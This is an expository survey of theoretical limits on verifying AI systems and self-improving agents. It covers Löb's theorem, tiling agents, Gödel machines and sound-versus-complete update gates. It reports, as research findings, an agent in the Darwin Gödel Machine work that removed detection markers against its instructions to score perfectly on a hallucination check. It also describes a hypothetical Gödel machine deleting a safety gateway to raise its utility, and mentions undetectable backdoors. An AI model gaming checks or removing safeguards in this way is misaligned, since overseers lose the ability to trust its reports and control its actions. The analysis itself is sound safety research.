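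In the competition, a question consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool settles the question if it proves the requirement or finds an input that breaks it. The best results on some of the test sets were:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Requirement | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable turn advice in given situations | 186 of 186 |
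| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system stays safe from every certified state | 12 of 12 |
| Wear predictors for aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Predictions stay in range and respond sensibly to changes | 62 of 62 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to the pixels don't change the answer | 160 of 200 |

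The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest image generator is much larger than any of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, but the generators all have only five inputs, and the tools settled a larger share of the questions about them. (The classifier questions are also harder than average, because the people who set them had removed cases that a simple method could prove.)

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 questions about it ranged from changes to a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 input values. The two image classifiers in the test set for transformers had only around 70,000 parameters, and their designers had cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. Language models can be many thousands of times larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers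 as largely out of reach for existing tools.

The test set closest to the office agent concerns text. A large language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses 30 numbers per sentence to classify it, for example as asking whether the user is talking to a robot. The tools try to prove that every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the same classification. A company could check a small filter for payroll data the same way, but the proof would cover only the filter, and a paraphrase nobody had thought of might fall outside the box.

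The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University wrote it over two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but they recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner as either wrong or missing a valid counterexample.

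A verification tool may be unsound because of an ordinary bug. Many tools also assume that networks compute with exact real numbers, but computers round. The organisers already require any tool that claims a violation to supply a counterexample, and they eventually want tools that claim safety to supply a proof that another program could check. Such a proof may be very long, whereas a counterexample is a single input.

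### How much of Agarwal's trilemma survives?

Agarwal calls the conflict between soundness, completeness and tractability a trilemma, and sorts existing methods by which two they achieve. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Bound propagation is sound and tractable but leaves some safe systems unproved. Scoring a system on a proxy for alignment, as developers do when they train a model on human ratings, is tractable and accepts every system that scores well, but it isn't sound.

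The first half of the argument is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from the theorem by Katz and colleagues if P ≠ NP and the verifier has to handle every network. Agarwal adds that the number of linear pieces in a network can grow faster than any polynomial. That growth alone doesn't make verification hard, since a verifier doesn't have to visit every piece.

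The second half, that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, comes from the threshold example, in which a system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A polynomial-time verifier can try only a limited number of inputs. If it tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, it has to reject every aligned system, because a misaligned system with θ = 0.06 produces the same nine outputs. This limit applies only to black-box verifiers, since a white-box verifier can read θ.

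This also undermines Agarwal's claim that the two halves are independent. Agarwal argues that the second half would still hold if P = NP, but then the NP-complete problem studied by Katz and colleagues would have a polynomial-time algorithm. That algorithm would read the weights and would be sound, complete and tractable for all the networks and requirements their theorem covers. So for white-box verifiers of such networks, the trilemma depends entirely on the first half.

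Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then tried to prove that it did so using interval bound propagation. The method succeeded for a smaller box covering 49 per cent of the square, but failed for boxes covering 64 per cent or more. Agarwal presents this failure as the gap that the second theorem predicts. Yet the method's success on the smaller box certified infinitely many inputs in one quick calculation, which a verifier that tries inputs one at a time could never do. An exact method could also easily determine whether the requirement holds on the larger boxes, because the 32 hidden units correspond to 32 straight lines, which cut the square into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. The failure of interval bound propagation there therefore doesn't show that the problem is intractable for every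 verifier.

However, cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a trained model can carry hidden behaviour that no efficient check can detect. In some cases, this holds even when the check can read the weights. This matters most to a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. A sound verifier would still protect the company by rejecting any model it cannot prove safe, but it might reject every model the supplier offers.

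### Yao's five barriers

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for complex behaviour. But to teach a system a safety rule, Yao says, they would need comprehensive examples of it, and nobody can produce those without already knowing what the rule requires in every context. Yao then claims to support this with five mathematical results:

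- Safe policies have measure zero among all possible policies, so a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe.
- Verifying that a policy is safe is coNP-complete, even if some error is acceptable.
- Learning to avoid rare disasters would take more examples of them than anyone could obtain.
- Safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can store.
- Training a system to be more capable generally works against its safety.

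Yao makes four main assumptions: the system can represent any yes-or-no function on some large, finite set of inputs; verification must cover the worst possible input; the risk of catastrophe never falls as alignment error rises; and society tolerates less error as systems become more capable, with the acceptable level approaching zero.

The coNP-completeness claim is in line with what Katz and colleagues proved, but it combines two kinds of worst case. A safety guarantee has to cover the worst input, but the complexity result also concerns the worst system, which a developer who wants one safe system can avoid. Yao acknowledges that engineers have successfully used model checking, a method for verifying hardware and software designs, for decades. Großmann notes that a standard form of model checking is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard in the worst case as any problem in NP.

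The measure-zero claim matters little unless you choose policies at random. The set of networks in which one particular weight is 0 also has measure zero, but a programmer can make such a network by setting that weight to 0.

The argument about shrinking tolerance also has a gap. Yao's theorem assumes that the acceptable probability of catastrophe always decreases as capability grows, and concludes that the acceptable error tends to zero. But a quantity can keep decreasing without approaching zero. For example, 0.1 + 1/C falls toward 0.1 as C grows. Yao's proof fills the gap by letting the potential damage grow without limit. But if damage is measured in deaths, as in the risk curves Yao uses, it cannot exceed the number of people alive. The acceptable error may still be tiny, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on testing.

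The paradox about examples doesn't apply to every rule, because some general rules don't need examples. The office agent's address rule covers more than 10^2000 possible requests in one sentence. Yao's argument is stronger for requirements such as "avoid harm", for which nobody has written a comparable rule.

Yao concludes that developers must limit capability, accept a risk nobody can rule out, or invent methods that don't verify behaviour against a specification. The gateway in the office agent does none of these. It doesn't limit the capability of the model M, and the company still gets a proof, though only that the rule about addresses holds.

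## Can a reasoner prove that a stronger successor is trustworthy?

The gateway protects the company without anyone having to trust M's judgement. But suppose the company also wants the agent to design its own replacement. The new version will delete files, sign orders and make other decisions that no simple filter can judge, and it will often foresee more than the old version does. The old version has to approve the new one on the grounds that it reasons correctly. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this hard.

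### Löb's theorem

Let F be a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic. People who rely on F presumably believe that whatever it proves is true. For a single statement P, that belief amounts to:

*If F proves P, then P.*

Löb's theorem is that a formal system F can prove "if F proves P, then P is true" only if F can already prove P. So if F can't prove a conjecture, it also can't prove that a proof of it in F would be correct.

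The proof uses a sentence X which says "if F proves X, then P". Gödel had shown how to write sentences that refer to themselves in this way. Assume that F proves the conditional above. Then:

1. If F proves X, it proves what X says, namely that P holds if F proves X. It also proves that it proves X, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting the two together, F proves P.
2. Step 1 is ordinary reasoning about proofs, which can be carried out inside F. So F proves "if F proves X, then F proves P".
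3. Combining this with the assumption, F proves "if F proves X, then P".
4. But that sentence is X. So F proves X, and by step 1 it proves P.

When P is "0 = 1", this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because if F proved that it never proves 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1.

### A chain of three agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that act only on proofs. Suppose agent A1 may take an action only after proving in the formal system F that the action is safe. A1 is deciding whether to switch on A2, which follows the same rule and also uses F. A1 can prove that any action A2 takes will have been proved safe in F. To conclude that A2 is safe, A1 also needs to prove "if F proves that action b is safe, then b is safe" for every b that A2 might choose. By Löb's theorem, F proves this implication only for actions that it can already prove safe. If F proved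 it for every possible action, F would also prove that harmful actions, such as mailing the payroll to a stranger, are safe. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents A1 from approving A2 on the grounds that A2 follows A1's own rule.

A1 can approve a successor on these grounds if the successor reasons from weaker axioms. Let F0 be the standard axioms of arithmetic, together with the facts about the office that the agents need. Let F1 be F0 plus the axioms "if F0 proves P, then P" for every statement P, and build F2 from F1 in the same way. Now there can be a chain of three agents:

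| Agent | Reasons in | Can prove the correctness of |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | F2 | F1 and F0 |
| A2 | F1 | F0 |
| A3 | F0 | Neither |

A1 argues that A2 acts only when F1 proves the action safe, and that whatever F1 proves is true, so A2's actions are safe. A2 approves A3 by the same argument, with F0 in place of F1. A3 cannot approve a fourth agent that reasons in F0, and would have to choose one that uses only part of F0. Each successor can also prove less mathematics than its predecessor. A1 can prove that F1 is consistent but A2 can't, and A2 can prove that F0 is consistent but A3 can't.

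Weaker axioms needn't make A3 slower or worse at planning than A1, and an office agent would rarely need the axioms that A3 lacks. The designers could also start with a thousand layers, enough for a thousand generations. That might be plenty for a product with a new version every year, but a system that rewrote itself every minute would use them up in less than a day.

The obstacle also arises only if safety depends on the successor's reasoning. If all of A2's messages pass through G, A1 can prove that A2 obeys the address rule without considering A2's axioms.

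### Trusting what one cannot predict

If A1 knew exactly what A2 would do, it could avoid the problem by proving each action safe separately. But an agent that could work out all its successor's choices would have little reason to build the successor, just as someone who could work out all of Deep Blue's chess moves would have had little reason to build Deep Blue. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a smarter agent in general terms, without predicting its particular actions. It requires a statement about everything A2 might do, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving such a statement.

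Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a simpler case in which the second machine only looks for proofs. Suppose a machine may act only after it has established P, and its assistant reports having proved P in F. The machine knows that the assistant makes no mistakes, but it can't infer P from "F proves P". It therefore has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can never act, even if it has a short proof that the long one exists.

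Letting the machine act on "F proves P" whenever it may act on P easily fixes these two problems, but not a third. The machine may be able to prove that F proves P(n) for every number n, but not that P(n) holds for every n. For example, let P(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". For any n, either a calculation confirms P(n), or n encodes such a proof, in which case F is inconsistent and proves everything. So F proves that each P(n) has a proof. If it also proved that every P(n) is true, it would have proved its own consistency.

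If we add an axiom saying that everything the system proves is true, including what it proves using the new axiom, then by Löb's theorem the system will prove every statement, so an agent that used the system could justify any action.

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows how too much trust can go wrong. An agent has to make sure that someone presses a button, and any day will do. Each day's version may leave the job to the next day's version if it can prove that someone will eventually press the button. Monday's agent reasons that Tuesday's agent will either press it or have a proof that someone will press it later. Because Monday's agent assumes that Tuesday's proofs are correct, it concludes that someone will press the button either way, and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

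### Weaker kinds of trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents. As Weaver describes them, each agent can justify switching on the next, and no agent falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor". Weaver's own proposal has a similar flavor, and it makes it easier to see how such constructions work.

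Weaver starts by adding the word "assertible" to F. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect justification. The system can infer "P is assertible" from P, but it has no general rule for inferring P from "P is assertible". Weaver proves that the enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system doesn't prove that they are all true. An agent may then act on "P is assertible" wherever it may act on P, which solves all three of the assistant problems.

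The approach assumes that the axioms of F are true, not merely consistent. Under that assumption, Weaver proves that the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that a false one is assertible. So designers who believe the axioms have a good reason to let the agent act this way, even though the agent couldn't prove that doing so is safe. The logic is also weaker than usual, because the agent can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

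Handing over actions is harder than handing over the search for proofs, because A1 has to accept every judgement A2 might make. In Weaver's system, each handover adds one layer of assertibility. If A2 acts only when it can prove that its goal will be assertibly achieved, A1 can prove only that it is assertible that the goal will be assertibly achieved. An agent allowed ten layers can therefore approve one allowed nine, and the chain would end as it did with F2, F1 and F0.

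To keep it going, Weaver replaces the numbers of layers with constants κ1, κ2, κ3, ... and adds the axioms κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1, and so on without end. Any finite collection of these axioms is satisfied if κ1 is large enough, so the whole collection is consistent. But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of them, since one can't count down forever. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as some unspecified very large number, and doubts that the problem has a standard solution as currently posed.

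Weaver's theorem about false statements covers any ordinary finite number of layers, but κ1 is not an ordinary finite number. The rule also doesn't seem to prevent procrastination. If every agent can either press the button or switch on the next agent, each can prove that the next one will act only with permission, so each has permission to pass the job on.

Weaver also mentions letting the second agent think but not act. This returns us to the assistant problems, which the system does solve, but the first agent then has to take every action itself.

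### Dropping an assumption of the proof

Another approach is to give up one of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem, as Ahrenbach (2024) does for logics of knowledge and belief in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. Step 1 of the proof used the fact that if F proves X, F also proves that it proves X. The corresponding principle for people, called positive introspection, is that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Ahrenbach shows that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief contain or imply this principle, and become inconsistent if their agents can also consider sentences about their own knowledge or beliefs.

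Löb's theorem no longer follows in Ahrenbach's two replacement logics, which drop positive introspection. They keep the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, and they let an agent believe something only if, as far as it can tell, it could also know it.

Unfortunately, an older paradox that Richard Montague published in 1963 still does. Let Y be the sentence "the agent does not know Y". If the agent knew Y, then Y would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know Y. That is Y itself, so we have proved Y. Ahrenbach's logics include the rule that agents know everything the logic proves, so the agent does know Y, which is a contradiction. This contradiction doesn't depend on positive introspection. The logics can avoid it by excluding sentences like Y, but Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like agents must allow them. The argument doesn't work for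 belief, because beliefs can be false. In any case, an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of F can't give up positive introspection, because F can always verify its own proofs.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate, as in work by Andrew Critch and others that Ahrenbach discusses. Two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If F proves that both cooperate, both programs will find the proof and cooperate. F can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem F proves that both cooperate, and they do. This works because finding the proof causes the programs to cooperate, whereas finding a proof that a dangerous action is safe doesn't make it safe.

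### Probability instead of proof

Löb's theorem applies to agents that demand certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as a slow process supplies it with theorems. For example, if it has no quick way to calculate a distant digit of π, it learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that the digit is 7.

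The definition treats each probability as a price. If the reasoner gives P a probability of 60 per cent, anyone can buy or sell for 60 cents a share that pays $1 if P is true. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition, and prove that every logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. The rough reason is that if the reasoner kept selling shares in P for 50 cents when its own later price would predictably be 90, a trader could repeatedly buy now and sell later.

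The reasoner never has to prove that its later beliefs are true, so it doesn't need the conditional that Löb's theorem prevents it from proving. It also handles sentences about itself. The probability it assigns to the sentence "the reasoner gives this sentence a probability below 50 per cent" approaches 50 per cent, and no trader can exploit the remaining uncertainty.

But these guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and point out that it doesn't make decisions. The company couldn't use the theorem to establish that its agent's beliefs are reliable today. The result also doesn't cover a successor with a different design, or one with the same beliefs but different goals.

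*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the decisions of agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In the paper's terminology, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self. The paper uses updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

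In one version of the theory, an agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every possible situation. A two-line proof shows that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and if outcomes depend only on behaviour, the two are equally good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that plans everything in advance never has to trust a later decision that it couldn't predict.

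The other version makes each choice when the situation comes up, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice has less than a one-in-three chance of being green, pressing red looks better, so it may end up with $5. Such an agent would have a reason to change its own decision procedure.

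To prove that this second kind of agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, Demski and colleagues assume the following:

- Forcing a later choice is worth exactly as much as learning that the later self would make that choice anyway.
- Each modification changes the response to only one situation, and cannot lead to further modifications.
- The agent expects its later self's best choice to achieve at least the value of the best combination of choices, even though it doesn't know what that choice is.
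- The agent is certain that the best action for the later situation, considered alone, also belongs to the best combination.
- The agent knows that its later self will maximise expected utility.

It follows that a modification gains nothing, because forcing a later choice can't yield more value than the best combination of choices, and the agent expects to achieve that value without forcing anything.

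This result allows for Vingean reflection, since the agent needn't know what it will do later. But the third assumption is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the principle they wanted to respect. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned research notes, relaxes the assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by some amount, a modification can look better by at most that amount. The problem goes away only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

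Even with all five assumptions, the agent may be indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone. The theorem also covers only modifications that fix a later choice in advance, not the construction of a cleverer agent. The proof holds whatever the agent values. An agent that wanted to leak the payroll could satisfy every assumption, and would then have no reason to give up that goal.

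Demski and colleagues hope to combine their results with logical induction, which would give a more realistic account of an agent that can't foresee its own calculations. This is difficult partly because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the agent would be unwise to carry out whatever it would have committed to at the start. They suggest some conditions that might solve this but haven't yet proved a theorem.

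### Legg's limit on provable power

An agent that hands over decisions also has to know whether its successor will be competent. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studies this for programs that predict each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. A program learns a sequence if, after some finite number of digits, it makes no more mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Legg gives the predictors unlimited time and data.

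For any predictor, we can generate a sequence that it always gets wrong by writing down the opposite of each guess it makes. The program that does this is only a few instructions longer than the predictor itself, so a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence with complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg shows that such predictors exist and need only slightly more than n bits.

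But beyond a certain level of power, we can't prove that a given predictor has it. Suppose F proved that some predictor can learn every sequence with complexity up to a million. We could then write a short program that searches F's theorems for one of this form and runs the predictor it describes. If the instructions took 10,000 bits, specifying the number one million would add only about 20. The result would be a predictor of about 10,020 bits that can learn all those sequences, which requires about a million bits. That is impossible, so F has no such theorem, provided that what F proves about predictors is true. The limit depends mainly on the length of a program that lists F's theorems. For standard axioms, that program is short compared with a modern AI system.

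This matters to an agent that wants proof of its successor's general ability to predict. But the standard is extreme, since it includes sequences that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. The successor may need to predict only a few kinds of thing. The theorem is also about how powerful a system is, which some safety proofs, such as the one about the gateway, don't depend on.

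### Do these results apply to real systems?

Engineers use programs to analyse other programs every day, despite Löb's theorem. They accept the axioms of their verification tools without asking the tools to prove that the axioms are true. The company could do the same with A2, if its staff believed in F and were willing to approve A2 themselves. This is a good reply to the claim that Löb's theorem makes successors unverifiable, but it doesn't solve the problem of an agent that has to approve successors without people. The agent's designers still need a rule for when it may approve one, and the obvious rules are too strict, inconsistent or open to procrastination.

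A more basic objection is that today's AI systems don't decide what to do by searching for proofs. Language models act on patterns learned in training and can approve a successor without proving anything, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't stop them.

People who study the obstacle reply that a system that modifies itself many times must judge each change extremely reliably. If each change independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that the goals survive a million changes is only about 37 per cent. Tests and informal arguments rarely justify confidence that the risk is even that low, so proof may be the only way to get it. But the calculation assumes that nobody notices and repairs the damage.

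Demski and colleagues acknowledge that theorems of this kind are a long way from yielding significant practical advice. They start with idealised agents because that is the easiest case. This is a sensible reason for doing the research, but it doesn't show that real systems will face the obstacle, particularly since the original difficulty depends on agents requiring certainty, which probabilistic agents don't. Developers can also avoid much of the problem by keeping the part of the system that approves changes fixed while the rest improves.

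## Can a fixed check guard a system that rewrites itself?

The best-known theoretical design for a self-improving AI system, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the check that approves rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that measures success. It looks for a new program together with a proof of this statement:

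*Switching to the new program now gives higher utility than leaving the current code as it is.*

When it finds such a pair, it switches. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching further, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. The machine often doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

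Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore every rewrite that it cannot prove is an improvement. The proof also has to cover any rewrites the new program may make, so the Löbian obstacle can hinder it. Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent system can prove false statements, so the guarantee needs axioms that are true of the machine and its surroundings.

Also, the proof shows that a rewrite is useful, which doesn't make it safe. Suppose the company measured its office agent's utility by the number of emails answered. A Gödel machine might then prove that deleting the gateway G is useful, and delete it.

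### Scores in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice. A coding agent might seem certain to benefit from a new testing tool, for instance, but the tool could confuse the language model that has to use it. Their system tries out each change on programming benchmarks instead. It starts with a single agent, made of Python code that lets a language model read and edit files, and repeats four steps:

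1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own tests, propose a new feature, and write it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents did all the redesigning, but they did not change the language model or the outer program that chose the parents and scored their offspring.

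Some related systems do without this fixed outer part. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole family line is.

Even a fixed check can fail if the system controls the evidence the check uses. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't used. The agent's code put special markers in the record of every real tool call. If the language model imitated such a record in its ordinary text, it copied the markers too, and the checker counted the result as invented. After only two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers from its code, which its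 instructions forbade. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

The agents couldn't see the checker's code in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it. The gateway is better protected because G inspects the message itself and doesn't rely on M's report of its contents.

### A candidate that is good only if rejected

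*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic gates that always either accept or reject a proposed update. Its first theorem is that no such gate is both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting all of them).

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let the current agent p be a program that outputs 0, and let V be any gate. The candidate q does the following:

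1. Run V to find out whether it would accept the update from p to q.
2. If V accepts, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

Like the model M′ in the argument by Melo and colleagues, q runs the verifier V on its own code and then makes the verdict wrong. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If V accepts q, then q is no better than p, so V isn't sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1, so V isn't complete.

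The argument works for any score that depends only on what programs do, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. They add a model of a familiar problem, in which whatever proposes the updates learns to exploit the gate.

A sound gate rejects q, and the company loses only an update that would have been useless if the gate had accepted it.

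A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, instead of judging every candidate, is also limited. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can return an improvement from every list that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. They put a version of q first on the list, followed by endless copies of p. This q outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise. The searcher therefore makes a mistake if it picks q, gets no improvement if it picks p, and misses q if it picks nothing.

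Searching a list for an improvement is no easier than judging a single candidate, at least if the searcher has to handle every list, though Moser and colleagues present it as a task that looks easier. A shorter proof uses a list that contains only one candidate, repeated forever. The searcher returns that candidate if and only if it is an improvement, so it would be the gate that the first theorem rules out. A searcher might still do well on ordinary lists with many good updates.

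Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses ten coins before each verdict and is wrong with probability at most one third. An ordinary program could run the gate on all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. That program would be a sound and complete gate that uses no randomness, and no such gate can exist. The same argument works for any number of coins, provided the gate always stops.

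Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to construct, but q still exists. A system that sees which of its proposals pass can also gradually learn to predict the gate. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't an algorithm that always halts with an answer, but the person may still judge wrongly.

A gate can also require a proof with each update, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. For their simple score, this happens because the old program may run forever without anyone being able to prove that it does. If the company already knows that its current agent scores 0, a record of the new program's run is enough to prove any real improvement. For the address rule, the difficulty is with the new program, because no single run can prove that it will never break the rule.

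### What a bounded test can miss

Moser and colleagues restore a guarantee by limiting how many proposals the gate considers, how long it waits for each, and how long it runs each candidate. The gate tries the candidates in turn and returns the first that scores higher than the current agent within the time limit. The gate always finishes, never returns a candidate with a lower or equal score, and finds an improvement if there is one among the proposals that arrive in time.

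The candidate q no longer causes trouble. It would have to run the whole gate before answering, but the gate takes longer than the time allowed for one candidate, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues prove that this score can rise with every update while the true score falls. Suppose the office agent has ten kinds of task, and the company's test allows one minute for each. The first version does all ten correctly but takes two minutes over each, so it scores 0 on the test. Every update makes one task fast and breaks another:

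| Version | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and the company ends up with an agent that fails at half its work, which could include checking a client's identity before sending a contract. Nothing in this example tries to deceive the gate.

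If the company repeated the test with a three-minute limit, version 0 would score 10 and version 5 would score 5, so the loss would be obvious. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a larger limit for this reason. They leave open how fast a system could drift if it adapted to the test schedule.

This kind of drift happens because the gate compares each version with the last one on an incomplete measure. A proof of the address rule doesn't have this weakness. If the company proves that each version never writes to an address outside L, the thousandth version obeys the rule as strictly as the first.

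### Small errors over many updates

Many practical gates are classifiers, which sort updates into safe and unsafe using features that the two groups partly share. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how much this overlap impairs a gate over a long run of updates.

Suppose a system proposes a million updates, and the company will tolerate approving one unsafe update on average, even if all million are unsafe. The gate must then have at most a one-in-a-million chance of approving any given unsafe update. If the scores of safe and unsafe updates form two bell curves one standard deviation apart, a threshold this strict would also reject nearly all the safe updates, approving only about 87 in a million. A sound verifier that recognised half of those million safe updates would approve 500,000 of them and no unsafe ones.

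These numbers depend heavily on how much the two curves overlap. By the same formula, a gate whose curves were five standard deviations apart would approve about 600,000 safe updates. But Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three test systems, and at that separation the gate would approve only one or two.

Scrivens's verifier approves updates that stay close to a parameter setting already known to be safe. For example, if the safety margin is 10 and changing the parameters by one unit can shift the behaviour by at most 2, every change smaller than 5 units is safe. On GPT-2, an early language model, the verifier approved about 35 per cent of the safe updates. That result relied on an estimate of how much the behaviour could shift per unit of change. With a proven limit on that shift, the method worked only for updates to at most 17,408 parameters.

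### Does safety survive the next change?

Before updating a safe system, a company would like to know whether it will stay safe. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns every program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that the rule depends only on what the program does, that it makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe both before and after the update. Gumbau Mezquita then proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version has the same safety status as the current one. This is another application of Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status is a semantic property.

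Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions that do not follow. The first is that no algorithm can decide whether a system will be safe after it modifies itself, even when the system is already known to be safe. The second is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modification leaves it answering at most the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The undecidable part is whether a program was safe to begin with.

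Other modifications do pose Gumbau Mezquita's problem. Suppose the first version of an office agent runs some program T and, if T halts, drafts an email that would send the payroll to a stranger. This version never sends its drafts, so it obeys the address rule whatever T does. The second version sends its drafts, so it breaks the rule if and only if T halts. No algorithm can predict for every T whether the second version will break the rule.

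But the company can choose which modifications to allow. If the agent may rewrite M in any way while G, L and the barriers around M stay fixed, the original proof covers every later version. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem may not apply to a system that can make only certain changes, though such a system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. Here the loss is small, because M can still become any program that fits on its hardware. But this arrangement doesn't guarantee that later versions will meet requirements that depend on M's judgement, such as signing only sensible orders.

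*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies a similar restriction to software for running AI agents. The software's self-improvement loop can tighten its own limits but cannot loosen them. A program checked every case in a bounded model of the software and found no way around the safety gate, and this core guarantee held through six further releases. To show that the checker could report a failure, the developers also gave it deliberately broken models. The check covers only the model, so developers must also compare the real software's behaviour with the model's.

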